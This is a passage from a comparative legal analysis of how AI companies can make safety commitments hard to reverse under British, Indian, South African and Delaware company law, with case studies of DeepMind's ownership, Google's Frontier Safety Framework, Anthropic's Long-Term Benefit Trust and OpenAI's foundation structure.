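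A safety clause in the articles is safer, because section 166(1) requires directors to follow them. Section 166(2) also helps a cautious director, because it requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. British directors need only have regard to the community while they promote the company's success.

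The Supreme Court of India's 1991 decision in *V.B. Rangaraj v V.B. Gopalakrishnan* gives another reason to put commitments in the articles. Two branches of a family held equal numbers of shares in a private company and had agreed that anyone who wanted to sell would first offer the shares to their own branch. One member sold to the other branch instead. The court upheld the sale because a restriction on transfer that did not appear in the articles bound neither the company nor the shareholders.

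That is much harsher than English law, which would generally treat the agreement as binding on the people who made it. Indian judges have since doubted *Rangaraj*. In *Vodafone International Holdings v Union of India* (2012), Justice Radhakrishnan disagreed with it, though the case was about tax and did not depend on the point. The 2013 Act also makes agreements about transfers of a public company's shares enforceable as contracts.

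But in *World Phone India v WPI Group* (2013), the Delhi High Court held that a shareholder could not rely on a veto that the parties had left out of the articles. A safety trustee's veto looks more like that veto than like a restriction on selling shares. An Indian version of the example company should therefore copy the trustee's veto into its articles before anyone needs to use it.

### South Africa: a clause that nobody may amend

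South African law allows the strongest wording. Under section 15(2) of the *Companies Act, 2008*, a company's Memorandum of Incorporation (its constitution) can impose extra requirements for amending a restrictive condition or "prohibit the amendment of any particular provision". English law has not allowed such a prohibition since at least *Allen v Gold Reefs*.

Lenders use these rules. *The legislative framework determining capacity and representation of a company* describes companies that exist for one limited purpose, such as holding assets that back a loan. Their memorandum must either prohibit amendments to the clause that limits their purpose or require someone else's approval, such as that of a trustee for the lenders. The article recommends adding a clause that denies the directors any authority to act outside the purpose, and protecting that clause too. A safety trustee could have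 the same role as the lenders' trustee, but act for the public.

The company must add "(RF)", for "ring-fenced", to its name. If its public filings also draw attention to a restrictive condition, the law treats outsiders as knowing about it. A customer who bought an untested model would find it harder to claim not to have known about the condition than a customer in Britain, where outsiders need not check the articles.

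The memorandum binds each director as well as the shareholders. Under section 15(7), any part of a shareholders' agreement that is inconsistent with the memorandum is void, so the founders and investors cannot avoid the safety clause with a private contract.

The founders and investors may still be able to avoid the safety clause in other ways. Section 20(2) allows shareholders to ratify, by special resolution, an act by the directors that breached a limit in the memorandum. The founders and investors hold 85% of the example company's votes, so they could keep the safety clause and ratify each breach. The memorandum can raise the majority needed for a special resolution, and a company that relies on a prohibition should do this. Shareholders with 75% of the votes could also approve a sale of the whole business to a new company that has no safety clause.

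A complete prohibition is risky for a technical rule because the shareholders could not replace an outdated test. The prohibition should protect only the requirement that an outside evaluator report before a release. The trustee could then update the test and the threshold under a procedure in the clause, without amending the memorandum.

South African boards can also turn some policies into formal company rules. Under section 15(3) and (4), a board may make rules about governance on matters that the Act and the memorandum do not cover. A rule takes effect 10 business days after the company files it, or on a later date set in the rule, and becomes permanent if the shareholders ratify it by ordinary resolution at their next general meeting. It binds the directors, which makes it more formal than a British board's resolution. But the board can usually amend or repeal its rules, and a court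 might not accept that a rule about releasing AI models concerns governance.

### Who must agree to undo each commitment

The table assumes that, wherever the law allows it, the company has made changes conditional on the consent of an outside safety trustee who holds no shares.

| Country and device | Who must agree to undo it | Could a sole owner undo it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: entrenched article | 75% of votes cast and the trustee, or all the members | Yes |
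| Canada: unanimous shareholder agreement that the trustee has signed | Every party, unless the agreement sets another procedure | No, unless the agreement allows it |
| Australia: further requirement | 75% of votes cast and the trustee | No, on the wording of section 136 |
| Singapore: entrenching provision | 75% of votes cast and the trustee, or all the members | Yes |
| India: entrenched article | 75% of votes cast and the trustee | Probably not |
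| South Africa: extra approval required | 75% of votes cast and the trustee | No, but the owner could ratify a breach |
| South Africa: amendment prohibited | Nobody can amend the clause without a court order | No, but the owner could ratify a breach |

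## How have British AI developers been governed in practice?

DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI developer, reportedly had a contract to protect its most powerful technology when Google bought it in 2014. Its leaders then spent years seeking a more independent structure, until Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in 2021. A single share now carries every vote in DeepMind's main British company, and the safety policy for DeepMind's models is Google's.

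Public filings show who owns DeepMind. The evidence for the contract and the talks is weaker because the documents are not public and the accounts come from a magazine article, a newspaper report and a book.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it for $600m in January 2014. In 2019 Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual tasks as well as people can.

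Hodson's source for this was one unnamed person who knew about the sale and thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* repeated the story but added no evidence.

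If the report is right, DeepMind was well placed to bargain when it signed, since it had cash and did not need to sell. But the sale put Google in control of both parties to the contract. If Google broke the contract, DeepMind would have to sue, and Google could replace any directors who tried to do so. Google could also have DeepMind agree to end the contract. Nobody else could bring a derivative claim, because Google's group held all the shares.

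The founders would have been in a stronger position if they had signed the agreement personally, as sellers of their own shares, because they could then have refused to release Google from it and asked a court for an injunction themselves. The contract could also have given the members of the Ethics Board a right to enforce it. Hodson does not report whether the founders signed personally or whether the board members had such a right.

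It is also unclear when the Ethics Board would have taken control. It was to control AGI "whenever it may be created", but researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Unless the contract defined the term or named someone to decide, Google could always argue that its latest model was not AGI. A score on a named hacking test is a much cruder trigger, but a judge could apply it.

Google's reorganisation in 2015 created another problem by making it a subsidiary of a new company, Alphabet. Alphabet would not have been bound unless it had accepted the agreement too, although 9to5Google presumed that the agreement then covered the wider group.

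### What the hospitals had that the public did not

DeepMind's health business shows the difference between a contract and a public statement. According to Hodson, Suleyman launched the business in February 2016 and later signed agreements with four large NHS hospitals. Suleyman also wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the business would become part of Google's health operation, and gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

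Hodson thought Suleyman's promise seemed to have been broken. DeepMind replied that none of its contracts had moved to Google, and that they would move only with the hospitals' consent. It also denied that the change meant patient data could be used for other Google products. The hospitals could therefore refuse a transfer. A patient who had relied on Suleyman's words might have had rights under data protection law, but had no contract with DeepMind to enforce.

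Suleyman had also set up an independent review panel for the health work. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was more for show than for real oversight. He had asked for powers like those of a non-executive director (a board member who does not help run the business), and people familiar with the exchange told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement by saying that members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. That freedom is useful, and company directors usually lack it, but they can vote against a decision. Bracken's request suggests that the panel could only comment.

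### Project Mario

Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next stage. Mallaby spoke to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book is better evidence of what DeepMind wanted than of what Google would have accepted.

The talks began in autumn 2015 under the name Project Mario. One proposal was a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. To outvote the other, either company would have needed two of the independents to reach a majority of five.

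The proposal would have worked only if it also gave somebody other than Alphabet at least some of the shareholder votes. If Alphabet had still owned all the shares, it could have used an ordinary resolution under section 168 to remove the six directors it had not chosen. Extra votes of the kind in *Bushell v Faith* could not have protected those directors, because such votes attach to shares and the directors would have owned none. Alphabet could have promised not to use its power of removal, but it is uncertain whether a court would enforce that promise.

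DeepMind's leaders also had a plan to leave with $1bn of outside backing. This gave them leverage that did not depend on company law, because Google could keep the company's software and patents but could not make the researchers stay. In 2019, Hodson similarly described the staff's personal loyalty to Hassabis as a source of power over DeepMind's only shareholder.

But $1bn would not have lasted long. DeepMind lost £282m in 2017, even after charging other Alphabet companies £54m for its services. At that rate, the money would have covered less than three years of losses. By 2024, the same sum would have covered about eight months of the British company's costs. To become independent, DeepMind would have needed another source of money and computing power on the scale that Google provided, and a new investor might have wanted just as much control.

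### How the talks ended

Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet had called off the negotiations in late April 2021. The options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* also relied on the Journal's report, by Parmy Olson, so it does not independently confirm Singh's account.

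The two options would have changed DeepMind's legal position differently. In a partial spin-out, Google could have kept most of the shares and profit, while a single outside shareholder who cared about safety could have made entrenchment effective. If money was the main obstacle, a partial spin-out was a fairly modest request.

The non-profit structure would have been a much larger concession by Google. The usual British form is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares for a parent to own. Google would therefore have had to rely on contracts for access to research it was paying for, and those contracts would have had to remain in force during any disagreement about safety. As a listed company with its own shareholders, Google unsurprisingly refused.

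### One share, one vote

DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that DeepMind Technologies Limited has issued one ordinary share, which carries one vote. DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company, owns that share. Companies House's *Persons with significant control*, part of the public register, has listed DeepMind Holdings since November 2019 as controlling at least 75% of the votes and having the right to appoint or remove directors. Before that, it listed Alphabet.

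The companies that matter here are as follows, starting from the top of the group:

| Company | Incorporated in | Part in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Inc. | Delaware | Ultimate parent |
| Google LLC | Delaware | Intermediate parent, which has promised DeepMind financial support |
| DeepMind Holdings Limited | England and Wales | Owns DeepMind's only share |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | England and Wales | Provides research and development services to the group |

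"Google DeepMind" is not in the table because it is the name of a business unit Google formed in 2023 by combining DeepMind with its Google Brain team. DeepMind's directors said the change had no impact on the British company's operations.

As DeepMind's sole member, DeepMind Holdings could immediately repeal a safety clause by written resolution, even if the clause were entrenched. It could end a promise by the board just as easily, by directing the directors to drop it or by replacing them. A contract with an outsider would survive any of these steps, so a hospital or public body that wanted a lasting commitment from DeepMind should ask for a contract that Google LLC also signs.

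Google LLC needs to sign because a promise by the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, might not cover the releases people care about. All of DeepMind's £1.325bn turnover in 2024 came from research and development for other companies in the group. If another Alphabet company releases the finished model, an article forbidding DeepMind to release it would not apply. The article would have to stop DeepMind from handing an untested model to the rest of the group, which are its only customers.

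DeepMind's directors would also struggle in practice to defy the Alphabet group, for example by refusing to hand over a model. The company's only customers are in the group, which also provides its staff and financial backing. The staff are employed by other Alphabet companies, which charged DeepMind £1.012bn for staff and related costs in 2024. Google LLC has given a written assurance of financial support for at least 12 months from the date the directors approved the accounts.

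### What DeepMind's directors report

Large British companies must publish a statement explaining how their directors had regard to the factors in section 172. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* covers 2024 in about a page. The directors report that they acted in good faith to promote the company's long-term success. They say its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives", and they describe its risk management as effective and still evolving.

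The British company's two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, do not mention model evaluations, Google's safety policy or any decision about releasing a model. The risks they list in the accounts are competition, changing laws and the group's ability to attract and keep staff. This suggests that the work of assessing the dangers of Google's models happened elsewhere in the group, and that the two directors did not regard it as theirs to report.

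According to the statement, managers make the day-to-day decisions and report to the Alphabet board on compliance, research collaborations and business relationships, and the company's directors receive the same information. This is normal in a large group and does not breach section 173, provided the directors think for themselves about what they receive. But while the company is solvent, section 172 gives them little reason to disagree with the group, because the company's only member belongs to the group.

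### Whose safety policy is it?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs Google's most capable models, including the Gemini family. Its overview refers to "Google" and "we" without naming a legal entity. The framework is most naturally read as the policy of Google LLC, the Delaware company that runs Google's business, though it could instead be the policy of Alphabet, which is also a Delaware company. Nothing in the overview makes it a policy of DeepMind Technologies Limited, even though much of the research behind it took place in London.

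The seven duties in the *Companies Act 2006* therefore do not apply to the decision to adopt or abandon the framework. If the British company's directors adopted it too, the duties would apply to their decision, but Google could still change the original without asking them.

Google published four versions of its frontier safety policy in the 23 months from May 2024 to April 2026 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety*; Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Some of the changes were improvements. The latest version, 3.1, recommends stronger protection against theft for models that could help with weapons, cyber attacks or large-scale manipulation, and adds earlier warning levels for some risks. These improvements would have taken longer if the policy had been written into the company's articles and changing it had required an outsider's consent.

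Google DeepMind also warns that it may change its approach and expects the framework "to evolve substantially", so a customer could not reasonably treat the framework as a fixed promise.

The framework would be hard to enforce even if Google put it in a contract. It is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might create a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google can go ahead if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse risks, Google may take into account that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. For security, it can apply the framework's recommended level of protection, or it can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Almost every step depends on the company's own judgment, so a court asked to enforce the framework would face the same difficulty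 as Trower J did in *ClientEarth*.

Google's firmest commitment is to assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as access for a few trusted testers. Google can involve outsiders when it considers this appropriate, whereas the example company's policy requires an outside evaluator's report every time. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's new version, judged it better overall than the last one but found its governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

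### Who decides since August 2026

Google DeepMind's leadership also changed in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune (2026) noted that Kavukcuoglu works in California and does not have the title of chief executive.

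This changed very little legally. Chairing a business unit does not make someone a director of a British company, and Hassabis was not a director of DeepMind Technologies Limited during 2024. But he was the person most closely associated with keeping DeepMind independent, and much of its leverage came from researchers who wanted to work for him. That leverage is weaker now that he no longer runs the laboratory.

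Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Google needed nobody's consent for the move. If a contract or the articles of association had required the team to report to an independent director, somebody outside management would at least have had grounds to object.

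### British developers without a parent

The image-generation company Stability AI, the self-driving company Wayve and the research company Ineffable Intelligence are not owned by a large technology group, so they could use devices that are useless to DeepMind, such as an entrenched clause protected by one guardian's share. Their registered articles, which Companies House publishes for free, should show whether any of them has done so.

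The quickest place to look for entrenchment is the company's filing history, where it should appear as a notice on form CC01, a statement of compliance on form CC03 or a declaration in the application for registration. If none of these appears, the company has probably not entrenched anything, though a clause might still say that it cannot be changed without somebody's consent.

The articles themselves need a more careful reading. The articles of companies backed by venture capital are mostly about money and control, such as who gets paid first in a sale and who appoints directors. A reader looking for a safety commitment should check four things:

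- whether any article restricts the release or transfer of a model, rather than merely stating a mission
- whether the company has a purpose beyond its members' benefit, which would change what section 172 requires
- whose consent is needed to change those articles, and whether that person holds a share
- whether there is a "drag-along" clause, which lets a majority who are selling the company force everyone else to sell too.

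Drag-along clauses are common because buyers usually want every share, but they also make it easy to remove a guardian. If the founders and investors in the example company accepted an offer, a standard clause would require the safety trustee to sell its 1% on the same terms, and the buyer would become the sole member. Any drag-along clause should therefore exempt the trustee's share.

Reading the right company's articles also matters, because many start-ups put a holding company above the one that employs the staff and trains the models. If the holding company owns every share, a safety clause in the lower company's articles is as easy to remove as one in DeepMind's.

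A company may have made a safety commitment even if its articles contain no safety clause. Investors often put their vetoes in a shareholders' agreement, which normally stays private. Sections 29 and 30 of the *Companies Act 2006* require a company to file some unanimous agreements within 15 days, chiefly those that make a change that would otherwise need a special resolution, such as amending the articles. An ordinary promise among shareholders about testing models would not usually have to be filed, so a customer who wants to rely on one must ask the company for a copy.

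## Is a safety policy harder to reverse in a British company or a Delaware one?

Without special drafting, a safety clause is harder to remove from a British company's articles than from a Delaware company's charter. Repeal in Britain takes 75% of the votes cast, while in Delaware shareholders with a bare majority can install a new board and then repeal the clause with that board's help. Careful drafting can reverse this, because a Delaware charter can give directors who defend a policy more protection than British articles usually do.

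### Who decides what in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose company statute is the Delaware General Corporation Law. A Delaware company's main constitutional document is its certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter. The state's Court of Chancery hears company disputes, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the business, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Model article 3 does much the same in Britain. But Delaware has no equivalent of model article 4, so even shareholders with 85% of the votes cannot order the board to release an AI model.

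They can replace the board, though. Under section 141(k), a majority of the voting shares can generally remove directors without giving a reason. There are two important exceptions:

- If the board is staggered, so that only some of the directors face election each year, shareholders can normally remove a director only for cause, such as misconduct.
- If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

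Section 168 of the British Act has neither exception, although extra votes of the kind in *Bushell v Faith* can produce a similar result.

Under section 242, the board of a Delaware company must first propose a charter amendment and declare it advisable. A majority of *all* the voting shares must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. A class of shares also votes separately on any change that would harm its special rights. Members of a British company don't need the board to propose anything, and those with 5% of the votes can make the directors call a meeting.

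### Contracts that tie a later board's hands

Delaware judges distrust agreements that limit a future board's powers. In *Quickturn v Shapiro* (1998), a hostile bidder planned to replace Quickturn's directors. The sitting board had a "poison pill", a device that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive. It changed the pill's terms so that, for six months, newly elected directors could not cancel it to help the bidder. Delaware's Supreme Court struck down the change because a board cannot take away the powers that section 141(a) gives its successors unless the charter allows it. An English court reached a similar result in *Lee Panavision*, but it did so by examining the directors' purpose.

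In *Omnicare v NCS Healthcare* (2003), the NCS board had promised to put a merger to a shareholders' vote whatever happened, and two shareholders with a majority of the votes had promised to support it. Omnicare then offered more. The Delaware Supreme Court refused, by three to two, to enforce the arrangement, because the board had kept no right to withdraw if its duties to the other shareholders required it. English courts showed a similar concern in *Rackham* and *Crowther*, where the boards also had to advise shareholders who had not yet voted.

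Neither Delaware case undermines an ordinary commercial contract, such as a promise to a hospital not to release an untested model. That promise limits what the company sells without changing who governs it.

### From Moelis to section 122(18)

A contract between a company and one of its own shareholders is harder to classify. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to get its founder's consent before taking 18 kinds of decision, which covered almost everything a board does. A pension fund with shares in the bank later sued. In 2024 the Court of Chancery held that various parts of the agreement were invalid under section 141(a), according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*. The judge thought the founder could have obtained many of the same rights lawfully through the charter.

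Delaware's legislature responded within months by passing *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18) to the statute. The governor signed it on 17 July 2024. According to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*, a company can now agree by contract not to take specified actions, or to get someone's consent first. It can also promise that other people will act or refrain from acting.

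The new section applies despite section 141(a), but only to contracts with current or prospective shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. It would therefore cover a contract with the safety trustee, but not one with a hospital that has no shares. A contract also cannot do anything that the charter forbids. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that an express charter provision can limit the board's power to make these contracts, but a general statement that the board manages the company does not.

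On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling without deciding whether the agreement had been valid. Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed* explains that the agreement was at worst voidable, not void, because the company could have achieved the same aims lawfully, for example by amending its charter. A claimant's delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one (O'Connell and Lagoumis, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, 2026). The pension fund had waited about nine years to sue. The court also avoided ruling on the new section (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

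Shareholders who think a safety agreement is invalid should therefore challenge it promptly. They can also challenge what directors do under the agreement because, as Jenner & Block warns, section 122(18) does not remove directors' fiduciary duties.

The section may also cover contracts that are not called shareholders' agreements. *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery applied the section to a founder's employment contract in *Masimo v Kiani*, decided in April 2026.

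### The example company in both places

Suppose a Delaware company is otherwise identical to the example company, with the same four shareholders. Neither has a staggered board or special voting rights yet.

A policy that is only a board resolution is as easy to reverse in Delaware as in Britain, and nobody can sue to enforce it in either. Replacing the directors may be quicker in Delaware, where shareholders can normally remove them by written consent, while in Britain section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a meeting.

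Shareholders in a Delaware company may be able to sue over a wider failure to supervise safety. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, after a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had made no effort to set up its own system for monitoring food safety. Directors who repealed an AI safety policy and stopped monitoring the risk altogether might face a similar claim. But the claimant would have to show bad faith, and would probably be suing after the harm had happened.

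A contract with a hospital is about as hard to reverse in a British company as in a Delaware one. An English court would apply the *Fulham* test, which is whether the directors honestly believed when they signed that the contract was in the company's interests. A Delaware court would normally respect the decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. In both places, the contract still binds the company when the board changes.

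Delaware now has an advantage in agreements with shareholders. Either company could sign a contract with the safety trustee alone that forbids untested releases. But under *Russell*, a British company's promise not to alter its articles doesn't stop the members from altering them. The Delaware company can apparently promise the trustee that it will not propose a charter amendment without the trustee's consent. Every amendment has to start with the board, so an injunction enforcing that promise would also stop the shareholders from voting on an amendment.

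Hiatt (2025) notes that investors often use contracts with the company to keep their influence after their percentage of the votes falls. A safety trustee with 1% of the votes would need a contract for much the same reason. The trustee could also ask for a clause stating that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware courts have often accepted such clauses as a reason to grant an injunction.

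Such contracts may be hard for outsiders to discover. Quinn Emanuel warns that even a private company's other investors may not know about its agreement with a shareholder, and that such an agreement may be easier to amend than the terms of a class of shares. A hospital could rely on the trustee's veto without knowing that the trustee had given it up.

A Delaware company with few shareholders can also register as a "close corporation", which cannot offer its shares to the public. Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2012) allows shareholders with a majority of the votes in such a company to agree in writing to restrict the board. The founders and staff trust could do so with their 54%, but they would take on the directors' liability for the decisions they controlled. Venture investors might object, because the company would have to give up its close-corporation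 status before selling shares to the public.

The biggest difference arises when the safety policy is a clause in the company's constitution. Suppose the investors and staff trust, with 59% of the votes, want to repeal an ordinary safety clause, and the founders, with 40%, object. In Britain the majority can replace the board, but the new directors still have to obey the clause, because 59% is not enough to amend the articles. In Delaware the majority can replace the board with directors who will propose the repeal, and then vote to approve it.

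The Delaware rule is safer if the founders fail to vote, because the investors would still have only 45% of all the votes. At a British meeting, the investors could then repeal the clause on their own.

A Delaware company can correct its main weakness by requiring a vote of 75% of all voting shares to change the clause. Under section 242(b)(4), shareholders then need the same 75% to remove that requirement. Australian law similarly lets shareholders remove a further requirement only by meeting it.

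Delaware has no equivalent of the British exception for unanimous members, but the safety trustee still needs a share there because separate class votes attach to shares. It is less certain that someone without shares could block a charter amendment by withholding consent. The drafter should put the trustee's share in its own class and require that class to approve any change to the clause. The requirement should expressly cover mergers, because Delaware courts have allowed mergers to remove rights that a class could have protected by voting against an ordinary amendment.

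| Device | Who can reverse it in Britain | Who can reverse it in Delaware | Who can sue on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The board, or members with 75% of votes cast | The board | Nobody |
| Hospital contract | The company and the hospital | The company and the hospital | The hospital |
| Company's agreement with the trustee | The company and the trustee | The company and the trustee | The trustee |
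| Agreement signed by every shareholder | Everyone who signed, unless it says otherwise | Everyone who signed, unless it says otherwise | Those who signed |
| Ordinary constitutional clause | 75% of votes cast | The board and a majority of all votes | The company and its shareholders |
| Clause with a veto for the trustee's share | 75% of votes cast and the trustee | The board, a majority of all votes and the trustee | The company and its shareholders |

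The table covers only lawful reversal. In the second, third and fourth rows, the company can still break its promise and face the consequences.

A shareholder who wants to enforce the constitution may do slightly better in Delaware if the company has already promised an untested model to a customer. A British shareholder cannot use the limits on the directors' powers to stop a delivery that the company is already bound to make. If a Delaware company's charter denies the company itself the power to release untested models, section 124 of the Delaware statute lets a court set the contract aside, provided that this is fair and all the parties to the contract are before the court. The court can also order compensation when it does so.

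British law gives the trustee a different advantage, the unfair prejudice petition. Delaware has no general equivalent, so the trustee would have to sue there for breach of the charter, a contract or the directors' duties.

### Is Delaware better at protecting boards than promises?

It is partly true that British law lets directors bind themselves more easily but leaves more power with shareholders, while Delaware law protects the board's discretion and lets the board block charter changes. Both halves of this comparison need correcting.

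The part about contracts is out of date. The 2024 *Moelis* ruling made it risky to give one shareholder a broad veto, but section 122(18) now expressly permits such vetoes. Delaware may even be more permissive than Britain because of *Russell*. The two never differed much on ordinary commercial contracts.

In a Delaware company, only the board can start a charter amendment, but that protects a safety clause only while the clause's supporters control the board. If shareholders can quickly replace the directors, the British requirement of a 75% shareholder vote to amend the articles is much more useful.

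The Delaware board's veto can also prevent improvements. Suppose the founders and investors discover that the company's hacking test misses a new danger, and want the constitution to require a better one. In Britain, their 85% is enough to make the change if the clause gives nobody a veto. In Delaware, directors who dislike the change can refuse to propose it, and the shareholders have to replace those directors first.

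### What a public benefit corporation adds

A Delaware company can become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. If a British company has a purpose other than benefiting its members, section 172(2) instead requires its directors to promote that purpose.

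The balancing duty leaves directors a great deal of choice. If they are informed and have no conflict of interest, their decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. They owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people would benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Public benefit status gives directors a good defence if they delay a profitable model, but it seldom forces them to delay one.

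Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares between them can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2m are enough if that is less than 2%. The safety trustee in the Delaware twin has only 1%, so it would have to persuade another shareholder to join the claim. The company can also give up its status. Until 2020 the statute required a two-thirds vote to do this, but now the board and an ordinary majority of shareholders can amend the charter to remove it.

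### Anthropic: protecting the people who choose the board

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of shares, two of which each consist of a single share with no right to profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds the Class T share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The share has no expiry date. The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and new share issues cannot dilute it. It lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days.

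This structure uses Delaware law well. Section 141(k) prevents the founders from using their 50.1% to remove the directors chosen by the trust without cause. In a British company, the founders could remove them by ordinary resolution unless the trust's share carried extra votes. Charter amendments will also normally need the support of both the trust's directors and the founders. The board must propose an amendment, and the trust's directors form a majority of the board. The shareholders must then approve it, and the founders hold a majority of the votes.

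The board also has some power over the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without cause. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

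That one seat matters because the founders elect three directors. If the employees rejected the trust's choice, the trust would have chosen only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is a fair reading if they get their way on that seat, but the founders cannot overrule the trust alone.

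Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to the company's stock market filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees can choose careful directors, but a majority of those directors could still relax the safety policy.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that before the flotation the charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain events, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. It also required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary ones. But the trust's own governing agreement was not public in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check who might be able to change or dissolve the trust.

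The trust would also struggle to sue over the public benefit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which an investor would need about 22,500 ordinary shares to reach the $2m threshold. The trust's single share has no economic rights and is not for sale, so it apparently does not qualify. The trust's power to choose directors is much more practical than going to court.

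### OpenAI: a safety rule and a public enforcer

OpenAI has put more about safety into its constitution. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which California did not object to the restructuring. The Foundation's special shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Any change to the mission in the charter also needs the Foundation's approval.

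On safety and security issues, the charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty in a public benefit corporation to balance the two, and closer to a British purpose clause under section 172(2).

A safety committee of the Foundation can also stop a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow, because the company agreed by contract to give the committee an approval right. This combination resembles a British safety clause backed by a deed with a guardian, except that the committee decides case by case. The memorandum does not require an outside evaluator to report before a release.

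The arrangement depends heavily on the Foundation being willing to disagree with the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the two boards were almost identical when the restructuring took effect. The memorandum bars the committee's chair from the company's board and requires at least one more Foundation director to be off it within a year. Two such directors help, but they cannot outvote the rest. The Foundation's board can also give up its special shares.

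However, the Foundation must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a new mission, a change of control or a material reduction in its special rights. The memorandum gives the Attorney General time to act but no veto, and leaves the office's powers under charity law intact. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's Attorney General obtained similar commitments on the Foundation's control.

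Officials still need information to enforce a company's commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by campaigners who follow OpenAI's restructuring, lists what the company should include in its public report so that officials and the public can judge whether it is keeping to its mission. Those campaigners would have had much less to examine if the company and the Foundation had made a private agreement instead.

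### Which facts decide it

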